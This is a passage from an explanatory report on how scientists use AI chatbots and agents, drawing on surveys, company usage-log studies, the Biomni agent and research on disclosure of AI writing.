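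Wording cannot show how much a model contributed, as Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge, because generated text and lightly edited text leave similar traces. It also cannot identify a biologist who used a chatbot to analyse the data but wrote the paper alone. A search for English words misses papers in other languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies a related method to Korean text and puts the excess at 33.0% in 2026. The English abstracts of the same articles had changed a year earlier. In that study's tests, light polishing alone could not have produced the shift in Korean vocabulary, so at least some authors let a model substantially rewrite text in their own language.

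### What authors disclose

Researchers almost never disclose that they used AI writing tools. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that did, about one in a thousand. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. He and Bu estimate from the papers' wording that, in the first quarter of 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

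That ratio implies that AI was used in roughly 17% of the papers. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of 52% for biomedical papers in 2024 would raise the ratio to about 120 to one, although the two teams studied different sets of journals.

He and Bu may have missed some declarations of AI use because they counted only those in the methods and acknowledgments sections. Many journals ask for a statement in a separate section just before the references, and a few collect it in the submission form or cover letter. He and Bu's full-text sample also leaned towards open-access publishers, whose papers were easier to obtain.

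Researchers say they disclose AI use much more often than the low count suggests. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of just over 1,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature. A third had never disclosed their AI use when submitting or publishing, but 39% said they always did. If AI had been used in 17% of papers and 39% of the authors involved had declared it, about 7% of papers would carry a declaration. He and Bu found less than a tenth of that. Declarations in places the count missed could account for part of the difference, and disclosure may have grown since early 2025. People probably also overstate how often they do what journals ask of them.

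*Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) attributes low disclosure to fear of stigma. He and Bu did not ask any authors for their reasons, but suggested that authors might fear harsher reviews, and that many do not know the rules or cannot tell whether correcting grammar counts as using AI. Medical researchers reported the strictest habits in Springer Nature's survey, where 70% said they always disclosed AI use, compared with 34% in science and engineering.

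### Which researchers use chatbots more

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that language models had helped with 72% of 2025 biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% from countries where most are. The estimates were highest for South Korea (85%) and China (82%) and lowest for the United Kingdom (28%). The British figure may be too low because the team used the same list of marker words for every country, and British authors already used many of them.

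Surveys also find high adoption in China. *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (2025) found that 59% of researchers in China and 57% in Germany used AI in their research, compared with 44% elsewhere. Elsevier later found that 69% of researchers in China used AI for work.

The usual explanation is that chatbots remove a language barrier. The survey by Liao and colleagues supports this only for editing, where non-native English speakers used models significantly more. They did not use them significantly more for any other kind of task, including drafting text. The Korean abstracts suggest that the explanation is incomplete, since authors who write in their first language have no such barrier.

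The one difference Liao and colleagues found across all tasks was that non-White researchers used models more often than White researchers. They also write in their abstract that junior researchers use models more, but their test of usage frequency showed no significant effect of experience. Race and seniority are hard to separate in their sample because the White respondents were more senior on average.

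Later surveys show a clearer gap between career stages. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) covers 10,480 responses from March 2026. About 48% of researchers with under three years' experience frequently used AI for gathering information and for editing papers, compared with about 34% of those with 20 years or more. The gap is wider for coding agents. Just over a quarter of the doctoral students and postdocs in Anthropic's survey used them every week, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Anthropic attributes this to junior researchers being more at ease with the technology, doing more of the coding themselves and being under more pressure to publish, but the survey did not test these reasons separately.

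Adoption differs between fields for similar practical reasons. Among Anthropic's respondents, 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists used coding agents, compared with 6% in public health and 4% in education. In *It's difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision*, Marina Chugunova, who led the German study, told Horizons that researchers who mainly do manual, technical work were the most sceptical, because AI has little to offer them.

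Studies of wording also find the fastest growth in the physical sciences and engineering, but growth rates can mislead when fields start from different levels. Kousha and Thelwall found that the share of mathematics papers with forms of "delve" in their titles, abstracts or keywords rose more than thirtyfold between 2022 and 2024, from 0.02% to 0.72%. The share in the arts and humanities grew far more slowly but reached 1.67%, because researchers in those fields had always used the word more.

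Women use these tools less than men in several surveys, and researchers disagree about why. Chugunova and colleagues attribute the gap to familiarity. Women in the German survey knew the tools less well, but those who had started using them found them as helpful as men did, and the data showed no difference in ability or beliefs about AI that could explain the gap. In 2026, however, Anthropic found that respondents with typically male names used coding agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names. This gap persisted within the same discipline and career stage, and was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI in their research.

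The two findings may be compatible. Trying a chatbot once does not make someone familiar with a command-line agent, so the familiarity gap may have closed for chatbots and reopened for agents. If familiarity is the cause, training should narrow the gap, but only 16% of the policy researchers had learned to use AI tools through their university or employer, and 80% had taught themselves.

The German survey also included a small test of prompting skill. Participants saw a picture of a visual phenomenon and had to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it. Only 21.0% wrote a prompt that worked at least once when run ten times, and people who had received training did much better.

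## Which research tasks go through the chat window

Surveys can show how many researchers use chatbots, but few people remember exactly what they asked one last month. The companies that run chatbots have records of the requests. In the autumn of 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use their products. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has also released logs from Asta, its assistant for finding and summarising papers. In all four sources, people mostly wanted help with reading, writing, coding or data analysis. In OpenAI's data, they almost never asked the chatbot to do a whole research project.

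### How a usage-log study works

The researchers choose a set of accounts or sessions and a period, discard conversations unrelated to research, have a language model label the rest by task, and publish the percentage for each task. Nobody has to read the conversations, which protects users' privacy and lets a small team cover hundreds of thousands of them.

It is difficult to decide which chatbot conversations count as research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) started from about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. One classifier removed educational use and everything unrelated to work, and a filter then kept only the occupations in which most research takes place. Because many people in those occupations are not scientists, a second classifier picked out the scientific work. The number of scientific conversations is therefore smaller than 15 million.

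The labels come from a model's judgment. In the tool that Anthropic's own teams use, a researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the study. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. In an account of opening this tool to outside teams, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the original conversations. Anthropic's staff rewrite their questions over several weeks. The outside teams could not do that, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there still gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

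OpenAI's researchers also saw only the labels. Critics objected that this rules out checking the labels by hand (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* ["580,000 ChatGPT messages reveal how scientists use AI"], reporting from coverage in *Nature*). The exception is the Asta team, which had GPT-4.1 label 30,000 queries but also published the anonymised queries, so readers can check the labels (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*).

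Whether a study counts messages or sessions affects its results as much as the labels it uses. Suppose the biologist with the forty mice asks a chatbot to compare the two groups, then to explain what a p-value is, then to write two sentences for the results section. A study that counts messages would record one analysis, one request to learn something and one piece of writing, while a study that gives each session a single label would probably record only data analysis.

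The OpenAI and Anthropic figures also weight users differently. *Science at the Frontier*, the OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), reports shares for the average scientist, so each person has equal weight. Anthropic reported shares of sessions, which gives heavy users more weight. For example, if one scientist sends 900 messages about code and another sends 100 about papers, code makes up 50% of the average scientist's messages but 90% of all messages.

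| | Liao, Shan and Chatterji (OpenAI) | Anthropic | Codreanu and colleagues (Google) | Haddad and colleagues (Asta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,819 academics with free accounts | Holders of consumer plans | Gemini users in research occupations | Users of two literature tools who opted in |
| Material | 580,186 messages | 207,049 sessions | 15 million interactions before filtering | 258,935 queries |
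| Period | 20 August to 22 September 2026 | 2 August to 30 September 2026 | | February to August 2025 |
| Most common uses | Reading, writing | Data analysis | General analysis, coding, manuscripts | Exploring a broad topic |
| Survey | 251 participants | 528 scientists | More than 600 scientists | |

### Reading and writing, or data analysis

The participants in OpenAI's study were heavy users. The 580,186 messages cover 34 days, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), or about 66 a week per scientist. That is ten times the average among the 1.3 million people OpenAI counts as advanced science users.

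Reading and acquiring knowledge made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication another 26.9%. Requests to carry out research from start to finish made up 0.4%. That last figure could be entirely classifier error, since wrongly giving that label to one message in 250 would produce the same result.

Claude users seem to do something different. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 128,914 sessions in Claude's chat window and Cowork and 78,135 in Claude Code, the coding agent, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis was the task in 33.7% of the chat and Cowork sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions.

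If each session has one label, about 51% of the sessions outside Claude Code are for tasks other than data analysis, data gathering and ideas. Reading and writing together can therefore make up at most about 51% of these sessions, compared with 55% in OpenAI's study.

The coding agent cannot fully explain the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, because OpenAI's data also includes messages to its own agent, Codex. Part of the difference probably comes from counting messages rather than sessions. Working through a difficult paper can take a dozen short questions, while an agent can run an entire analysis from one request, so reading makes up a larger share of messages than of sessions. OpenAI also has a separate category for writing research software, which may include some of the work that Anthropic classifies as data analysis.

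The two companies also studied different users. OpenAI studied academics who had applied for free accounts, whereas Anthropic studied anyone on a consumer plan whose session looked like research, which may include scientists in companies. But the use of applicants is probably not the main reason for OpenAI's result, because Axios described the same pattern in OpenAI's January report, well before the free accounts existed. In that report, writing and communication were the most common use among scientists and engineers, and analysis and calculation the least common. Researchers who mainly want code and analysis may choose Claude more often, but neither company can test this with its own data, which doesn't cover what its users do elsewhere.

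### Use compared with researchers' time

Anthropic went a step further than OpenAI and compared each task's share of sessions with an estimate of its share of researchers' working time.

| Task | Estimated share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions (chat and Cowork) | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
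| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Researchers spend about as much time gathering data as analysing it, but they use Claude for analysis in three to four times as many sessions as for gathering data. Anthropic attributes some of the gap to the physical work that gathering data involves. A chatbot can help plan which mice to weigh and when, for example, but it can't weigh them.

Anthropic also rated how capable AI is at each task. Tasks in the top fifth appeared about twice as often on Claude, and about four times as often on Claude Code, as the time researchers spend on them would predict. Anthropic concludes that use depends on how capable AI is at a task, which is plausible, but the comparison does not separate capability from convenience. Work already done on a computer is easier for a model to do and easier to paste into a chat window, so researchers would tend to use AI for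 it even if the model did it only moderately well.

In Anthropic's survey, 528 scientists ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, followed by data gathering. The table shows that Claude users underuse it for both tasks. Most respondents were active AI users in the life and health sciences, so mathematicians or historians might have ranked the tasks differently. EconoTimes describes the ranking as one of importance, so it doesn't necessarily show that scientists aren't using AI on the problems they find hardest, as Business Science Daily summarised it. An important task may be easy. For example, choosing a good question can matter more than anything else in a project but take only an afternoon.

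### Asking a chatbot for ideas

In OpenAI's study, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, while ideas accounted for 4.2% of sessions in Anthropic's study. OpenAI's figure is a share of people, and its minimum of three messages is less than 1% of what the average participant sent. Most scientists could therefore ask for ideas now and then while ideas remained a small part of their total use.

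Anthropic's figure may also be too low. Its researchers note that a scientist may work out a hypothesis in a session that the classifier labels as data analysis. In a separate sample from Claude Science, the company's workbench for scientists, ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions, slightly more than their share of researchers' time. The rest of the gap may exist because some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas or think current models are poor at it.

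OpenAI also looked at who supplied the idea in messages on ideas. According to 智东西, scientists brought a specific question and asked for help with it in about 35% of these messages, and asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in about 36%. In about 23% they asked ChatGPT to propose what to study, and the rest fit none of these categories. Liao, Shan and Chatterji add that scientists often ask for proposals while they are still exploring a direction, and usually supply the idea themselves once they are working on a specific question.

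许 reported that Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, fears that scientists who take ideas from chatbots will crowd into the same popular topics instead of finding new ones. The scientists Google surveyed reported a tilt towards safer questions, which gives her worry some support, but they also reported more insights from other fields. Chris Liao, a co-author of the OpenAI study, replied that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas reach a finished paper or how they affect it. Researchers cannot learn this from chat logs alone, because a conversation ends long before a paper appears.

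Bik was also concerned that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid for peer review. The figure is the share of scientists who did this and doesn't measure how often they did it.

### How often scientists send an answer back

Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied whether scientists simply accept what ChatGPT gives them. They counted a request as followed up if the next scientific message in the same conversation, sent within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision. The average scientist followed up 31.8% of requests. The rate was highest for writing, at 38%, followed by 34% for research software and 34% for analysing evidence and theory.

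This figure measures how often scientists followed up in the chat, which is only a rough guide to how often they checked the answers. It includes a biologist who asks for a shorter paragraph, but not one who runs the script on a second set of mice, or opens the cited paper and finds that it is about rats, unless they return to the chat to complain. The share of answers that scientists checked could be well above or well below a third.

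Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. Perhaps they are more careful with difficult work, in which case they may have let errors through in the easier answers they didn't follow up on. Or ChatGPT may get difficult requests wrong more often, and the easier answers had fewer errors to find.

A Stanford group, one of Anthropic's outside teams, studied Claude conversations of all kinds and found a similar division of work. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted the output instead of using it unchanged. Even people who directed the work closely differed in how well they understood what Claude produced.

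In OpenAI's survey of 251 participants, the most common difficulty was the time needed to check and correct answers, which 45.4% listed. Google's respondents also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that once AI makes analysis fast, experiments and validation become the bottleneck.

### Chatbots alongside specialised models

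Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs don't cover the AI tools that scientists use outside those companies' products. Codreanu and colleagues tried to fill this gap with an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, for purposes such as predicting protein structures, discovering materials and forecasting the weather. They sorted the Gemini logs, the inventory and the survey answers by the same list of scientific tasks so that they could compare them.

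Scientists used Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. They used specialised models for field-specific prediction, data generation and classification, and the two sets of tasks overlapped little. The surveyed scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants, so a count of chatbot users leaves out a large part of AI use in science.

Codreanu and colleagues call chatbots and specialised models complements, which in economics means that more use of one raises demand for the other, as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink. For example, a biologist might get a protein's predicted shape from AlphaFold, then ask Gemini for a script that compares it with fifty related proteins, which would have been too tedious before. But the small overlap in the tasks they are used for shows only that chatbots are not replacing specialised models. The overlap would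 also be small if scientists used both for unrelated work and neither affected the other.

### What people ask a literature tool

Asta is more specialized than ChatGPT or Claude, and its logs show in the most detail how researchers phrase their requests. Its two parts are PaperFinder, which returns a ranked list of papers, and ScholarQA, which writes a short report with citations. Haddad and colleagues compared both with Semantic Scholar, an ordinary academic search engine.

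Requests to Asta averaged about 17 words in PaperFinder and 37 in ScholarQA, compared with about five in Semantic Scholar, where 98% of queries were strings of keywords. Some users pasted in whole paragraphs of a draft before asking a question. One asked how often to collect mosquitoes for dengue surveillance. Another described an experiment with bacterial strains and asked for help explaining the results. Others asked for a complete methods section for a journal article, which only the person who did the experiment can write accurately, because no published paper records what happened in that laboratory.

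Simple requests were more common. The largest category was exploring a broad topic, with queries like "GLP-1 and diabetes". Keywords were still the most frequent style, so many people evidently typed into Asta what they would have typed into a search engine. Fewer than half of the queries set any condition on the papers to find, and the most common condition was the research method used.

Haddad and colleagues followed Asta users from their first query through their second to tenth, and then beyond. With experience, people asked more targeted questions and looked more closely at the citations behind an answer. They also kept using keywords. Following the same accounts over time is better than comparing newcomers with veterans, but people who disliked Asta had left by the eleventh query, so some of the apparent learning may reflect the departure of people who never looked at citations.

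The paper gives two sets of figures on repeat use that cannot both describe the same people. In one passage, about 40% of users sent at least two queries and fewer than 10% sent ten or more. In another, twice as many users sent several queries as sent only one, and more than half of those repeat users sent more than 15. That would mean two-thirds of users were repeat users and over a third of all users sent more than 15 queries. The paper's median of two queries per user fits the second set, because the median would be one if 60% of users had sent only one query.

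The two passages probably count different groups, for example everyone who tried the tool and a narrower set of accounts. Both the median and the first passage imply that at least half of the users sent no more than two queries. The share who became regular users is much less certain, and the paper is compatible with anything from under a tenth to over a third. A second query is also weak evidence of continued use, since it usually came within a few hours of the first.

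### Hours saved, by the users' own estimate

The surveyed scientists in OpenAI's programme estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken an average of 1.9 times as long without AI across eight kinds of research activity. The ratio was highest for software and code, at 2.83, and lowest for research administration, at 1.35.

Google's respondents reported saving just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. This saving is compatible with the 1.9 ratio if AI assists with only part of the working week. At that ratio, each hour of assisted work saves 0.9 hours, so saving seven hours implies about eight hours of assisted work a week.

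Two sets of estimates can agree and both be wrong. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity, and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it. Judging the time saved is especially hard for someone who cannot program. A biologist who got a working script from ChatGPT does not know how long it would have taken to write, and without ChatGPT might have dropped the analysis or asked a colleague. EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI had no comparison group working without the tools.

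METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and one of Anthropic's outside teams, is trying another approach. It has Claude estimate how long a coding task would have taken without AI, and compares that with the time the task actually took. When METR tested this on tasks from an earlier study, Claude's estimates correlated with the time developers had needed. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because estimates that were always double the true time would correlate just as well.

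OpenAI also asked survey participants to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% of the 250 who answered expected AI to bring it sooner. About 72% expected to gain at least three years. Mathematicians and statisticians were among the most optimistic, with 31% expecting the discovery within three years, compared with 10% of engineers. These forecasts come from people who like the product, and the most common reason they gave was that they would finish their tasks faster. When asked what limits their research, 51.8% chose time or staffing, but 43.8% chose money, which a chatbot can do little about.

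### Who took part and who did the counting

Everyone in OpenAI's study had applied for a free account, and the 251 who answered the survey had volunteered a second time. OpenAI awarded the first seats by lottery, so the winners are representative of the eligible applicants, but not necessarily of scientists. This probably affects the shares of messages less than the survey answers, because an enthusiast and a sceptic may both use ChatGPT mainly for reading and writing but would probably estimate the time saved differently.

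The lottery could have produced much stronger evidence. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so comparing their output a year later would measure the effect of the free account. That effect might look small, since many of the losers will have used other chatbots or paid for ChatGPT, but the comparison would not depend on guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken. Later rounds will not allow this comparison because OpenAI has dropped the lottery.

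Company staff wrote or co-wrote the three large studies. Chris Liao is affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, and is a paid contractor at OpenAI. His two co-authors also work for OpenAI.

Google's team includes researchers from MIT and several other universities, but most of its leaders work for Google or Google DeepMind. The Asta team works for the institute that runs Asta, but the institute has less to sell and has published its data.

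The main danger is probably that a company chooses what to study in its logs and which results to put in the headline, rather than that it publishes false numbers. OpenAI led with the 68% and the 98% instead of the 45.4% who struggled with checking.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, run their own studies on about 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that would help people break its rules, and the groups were free to publish unwelcome findings. It altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study and told the researchers which ones. The process was slow and costly, and the groups still depended on Claude's labels. None of them set out to study scientists in particular, but METR plans to look next at how much AI speeds up research.

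## What a chat interface gives to people who cannot program

Usage logs record what people ask a chatbot to do, but not whether they could have done it without one. People who cannot program gain the three parts of access (permission, results and judgement) at different speeds. A university can give all its staff permission in a day, and a chat interface can give results to almost anyone who can describe a problem, but the ability to judge those results spreads much more slowly.

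Giving researchers access to a tool often does not lead them to use it. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) surveyed 199 researchers at the University of Michigan in May 2024, all of whom wrote code for their research and had tried AI tools for it. The university gave them all free access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside the editor where programmers work. Only 29% had tried Copilot or a similar tool, whereas 180 of the 199 had tried ChatGPT. O'Brien suggests several possible reasons, including the university's heavy promotion of its own chat tool. A chat window is also easier for a newcomer, who can start by describing the problem.

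### The protein form and the mouse script

Besides permission and results, AlphaFold Server gives users some help in judging the results. Its form handles only one kind of question, so its developers could compare many predictions with structures that laboratories had already worked out and test what the confidence scores mean.

The confidence score does not measure whether the user submitted the right input. A biologist who enters a single protein may get a high-confidence prediction even if, in the cell, that protein pairs with another and takes a different shape. The user needs to know enough biology to include the partner, because the form cannot provide that knowledge.

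Wider access to predicted structures seems to have changed what biologists study. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold grew by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Laboratories kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, apparently with help from the predictions. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had turned to the newly described proteins. Their study covers AlphaFold as a whole, and many of these biologists probably looked up finished predictions in the database instead of using the form.

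The biologist with the forty mice has a harder problem. Permission takes a free account, and a chatbot can write and run a script that compares the two groups in a minute or so. But suppose the mice live four to a cage and the drug went into the drinking water, so that all the mice in a cage got the same treatment. Cage-mates also share food, noise and infections, so their measurements tend to resemble each other. A standard t-test treats the forty mice as forty independent pieces of evidence. If the correlation between cage-mates is 0.5, the variance of each group's average is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

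1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5

Forty mice then carry about as much information as sixteen independent ones. If the simple test gives a t-value of 2.5 and a p-value of 0.02, the corrected t-value is about 1.6, which with only ten cages gives a p-value of about 0.15. The simple script therefore wrongly reports the drug's effect as significant.

Both scripts run without an error message. The biologist knows about the cages but may not know that they matter. The model can state the rule about cages, but the request did not mention them. A good chatbot may ask how the mice are housed, and a biologist who has heard of the problem will mention the cages. Otherwise, the mistake does not show in the chart or the p-value. A colleague who knows statistics could still find it by reading the script and asking about the experiment.

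### What Biomni does with 458 files

An agent such as Stanford's Biomni can also choose the method, so the user does not have to ask for a test. Jure Leskovec, who led the project, told Stanford University that an agent needs tools to do more than talk.

Biomni's team used another AI agent to search about 2,500 recent papers in 25 biomedical fields for the tools that researchers use, according to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians. From the results, the team assembled 150 specialised tools, more than 100 software packages and 59 databases. This favours established methods, since a technique that few recent papers use is unlikely to be included. Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* lists 82 tools and 68 databases at launch, so the collection has changed, and different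 versions of Biomni may handle the same request differently.

Stanford HAI describes a researcher who attached 458 Excel files to a Biomni chat and typed a question. The files came from 30 people who had worn continuous glucose monitors, sensors that track blood sugar day and night. Biomni first looked for suitable tools and databases, and its language model then drafted a ten-step plan. For each step, it wrote and ran Python code. Biomni can revise a plan as results come in, and the user can read the plan, watch the work and interrupt at any time.

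Biomni cleaned the files and combined them into one dataset. It identified meals from spikes in blood sugar, compared body temperature before and after each meal, and wrote a report covering each participant and the group as a whole. The job took 40 minutes, and Leskovec estimates that a person would have needed at least 60 hours. He co-founded Phylo, which sells Biomni, and nobody appears to have done the same analysis by hand for comparison.

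| Step | Skill the user no longer needs | Decision the user may never see |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language request | Turning a question into a list of calculations | What a vague word such as "meaningful" will stand for |
| Choice of tools and databases | Knowing which software exists and what it does | Which suitable tools Biomni passed over |
| Plan | Designing an analysis | Which comparisons to make and which to skip |
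| Python code | Programming, and merging hundreds of spreadsheets | Cut-off values, time windows and the handling of missing readings |
| Run | Installing software and fixing errors | What Biomni changed after a step failed |
| Report | Drawing charts and writing up results | Which patterns to leave out |

Biomni stores its steps, so a user could look up most of these decisions. But a user who cannot read Python will not find a cut-off value in the code, and one who has never designed an analysis will not notice that the plan lacks a comparison.

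Biomni identified meals by looking for spikes in blood sugar. This method will tend to miss high-protein meals such as an omelette, because protein raises blood sugar much less than the same number of calories of carbohydrate. Digesting protein also releases more heat, so these are the meals that should warm the body most. The method may also count a stressful meeting as a meal, because stress can raise blood sugar too. According to Stanford University's account, the researcher's files included records of food intake, which would have been a more direct source if they were complete. Neither Stanford account explains why Biomni used the spikes.

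Biomni inferred the meals from blood sugar. A nutrition scientist who cannot program could object to this as soon as they read it, even if a programmer who knows nothing about nutrition had checked every line of the code and found no error.

The amount of data raises a similar problem. Scripps AI Enablement lists 227 nights of sleep data in the same analysis. If they came evenly from all 30 participants, that would be about eight nights each, too few to show much about one person's habits. A user has to know this before relying much on the findings about individuals.

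The two Stanford accounts also report the request differently. In one, the researcher asked for "interesting and plausible hypotheses". In the other, the researcher asked whether the data contained meaningful "thermogenic patterns", meaning patterns in how the body produces heat. Both requests may come from the same conversation. If the researcher asked about heat, a person with biological knowledge had already chosen the subject. If the researcher asked only for hypotheses, Biomni chose the subject as well, and a user without training would have had little basis for deciding whether it was worth studying.

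### Biomni's results and stated limits

Huang and colleagues published a paper on the AI agent Biomni in *Science* on 9 July 2026. They tested it on more than 400 tasks, according to epocrates' summary, which also reports that it matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases, identifying the genes behind a disease and finding new uses for existing drugs, and took minutes where people took hours.

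Results for an earlier version, from 2025, suggest that this performance comes partly from connecting a model to the right tools. According to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Biomni was about 85% accurate at diagnosing patients from their full genomes, compared with 5% for the language model Claude 4 Sonnet alone. Much of the gap probably comes from databases and genetics software that the model alone did not have. The comparison does not show how Biomni would do against another agent with the same tools.

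Phylo made that kind of comparison in February 2026 in *evaluating ai agents in biology*. It used BixBench, a set of short-answer questions that an agent can answer only by analysing real biological data, which is close to what a biologist with a spreadsheet wants from a chatbot. The commercial version, Biomni Lab, got 52.2% right, compared with 42.4% for Edison Analysis, another specialised agent, 39.5% for Claude Code and 38.5% for an OpenAI agent. The best score in the original BixBench paper was about 21%, so agents had improved quickly, and newer models have probably raised the scores again since February.

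Even so, the leading agent got nearly half the questions wrong. Phylo said the scores, taken at face value, are discouraging. They are compatible with the expert-level scores in the *Science* paper, because finding the gene behind a disease is a well-defined task with large databases to search, whereas an open analysis involves many small choices like the ones about meals. A user who cannot judge the answers cannot tell which ones are wrong.

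Biomni was also good at writing protocols for molecular cloning, the copying of a chosen piece of DNA into a cell. In ten tests of the 2025 version, experts scored its protocols about 4.5 out of 5, as high as they scored protocols by human experts and higher than those by trainees. A trainee could get a better protocol from Biomni than they would write themselves. For the *Science* paper, researchers also followed one protocol in the laboratory exactly as Biomni wrote it, and the cloning worked the first time. Huang and colleagues noted that this was a single demonstration.

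According to Stanford HAI, Biomni's developers say it still struggles with clinical judgement, new kinds of experiment and deep biological reasoning. Their tests also left out important areas of biomedicine, and Biomni can do very little physical laboratory work. Because it can produce plausible but wrong results, they insist that a scientist check its work. This limits its value to non-specialists, who can get a result but may be unable to check it.

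### Scientists who program a little

Most scientists who use chatbots for code fall between professional programmers and people who have never written a script. O'Brien's survey covers this middle group. Respondents had a median of six years of programming experience, and O'Brien excluded anyone who programmed less than once a month, so the survey is more informative about people with patchy skills than about people with none.

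O'Brien interviewed 14 researchers and obtained chat logs from ten of them. They mainly used chatbots for help with programming languages they only partly knew. One had worked only in R, a language for statistics, until a new job required Stata. Another inherited Python code from a previous research assistant. Experienced programmers had the same problem because fields change languages. A professor with 22 years of coding experience, who had moved from FORTRAN to MATLAB to Python, called ChatGPT "1,000 times easier" than official documentation.

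A chatbot makes it easier for these researchers to move between tools, which is a good deal of scientific work. But the researchers with the most computing training also relied on it most. In computer and information science, 59% used AI most times they programmed, compared with 28% in the life sciences. The life scientists may have needed it less or found it harder to use.

Eleven of the 14 checked generated code by running it and looking at the output. Only two described testing it with inputs chosen for that purpose. Four relied at least partly on the chatbot's own explanation of the code, which O'Brien calls circular because the explanation may contain the same mistake as the code.

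Chatbot users can mistake a scientific decision for a technical one. In one of the logs, a research assistant with a year of coding experience had inherited a script of more than 1,000 lines for an online experiment. She asked ChatGPT which of two blocks of code to use to check that participants were paying attention. ChatGPT recommended one for its better style and error handling. But one block told people who failed the check to turn up the volume and try again, while the other did not mention the volume and allowed up to two more attempts. The choice could affect who stayed in the experiment, and nobody had made it on scientific grounds.

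O'Brien found other logs in which researchers missed faults in generated code, but with only 14 volunteers from one well-funded university, it is unclear how common this is. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a better one would probably notice that the two blocks do different things, but someone would still have to decide which way of handling participants was right.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

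Agents have since taken over some of this work. A much larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Most sessions were unrelated to science, although scientists were among the larger occupational groups.

Claude read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions in it. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and which approach to take. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and which commands to run. This division can mislead in scientific work, because choosing a cut-off value for blood sugar looks like an execution detail but can determine the finding.

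Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was for knowledge of the problem, so someone with no coding background could be rated highly. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual case.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
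|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% |
| Gave up without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

A session is a verified success if Claude judged it successful and found firm evidence, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation. The figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and broad type of user occupation. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject appears to bring most of the benefit.

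Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The two groups reached at least partial success at almost the same rate, 89% and 88%. This is the best evidence so far that people outside software can get working code from an agent.

Some of the gap between novices and experts may come from the way Anthropic measured it. Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. A session that goes badly may therefore make its user look like a novice. Novices may also be less likely to run tests or save their work, which would leave less evidence of success. That would affect the verified success figures more than the looser ones, in which novices still failed to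 achieve even partial success more than twice as often as other users.

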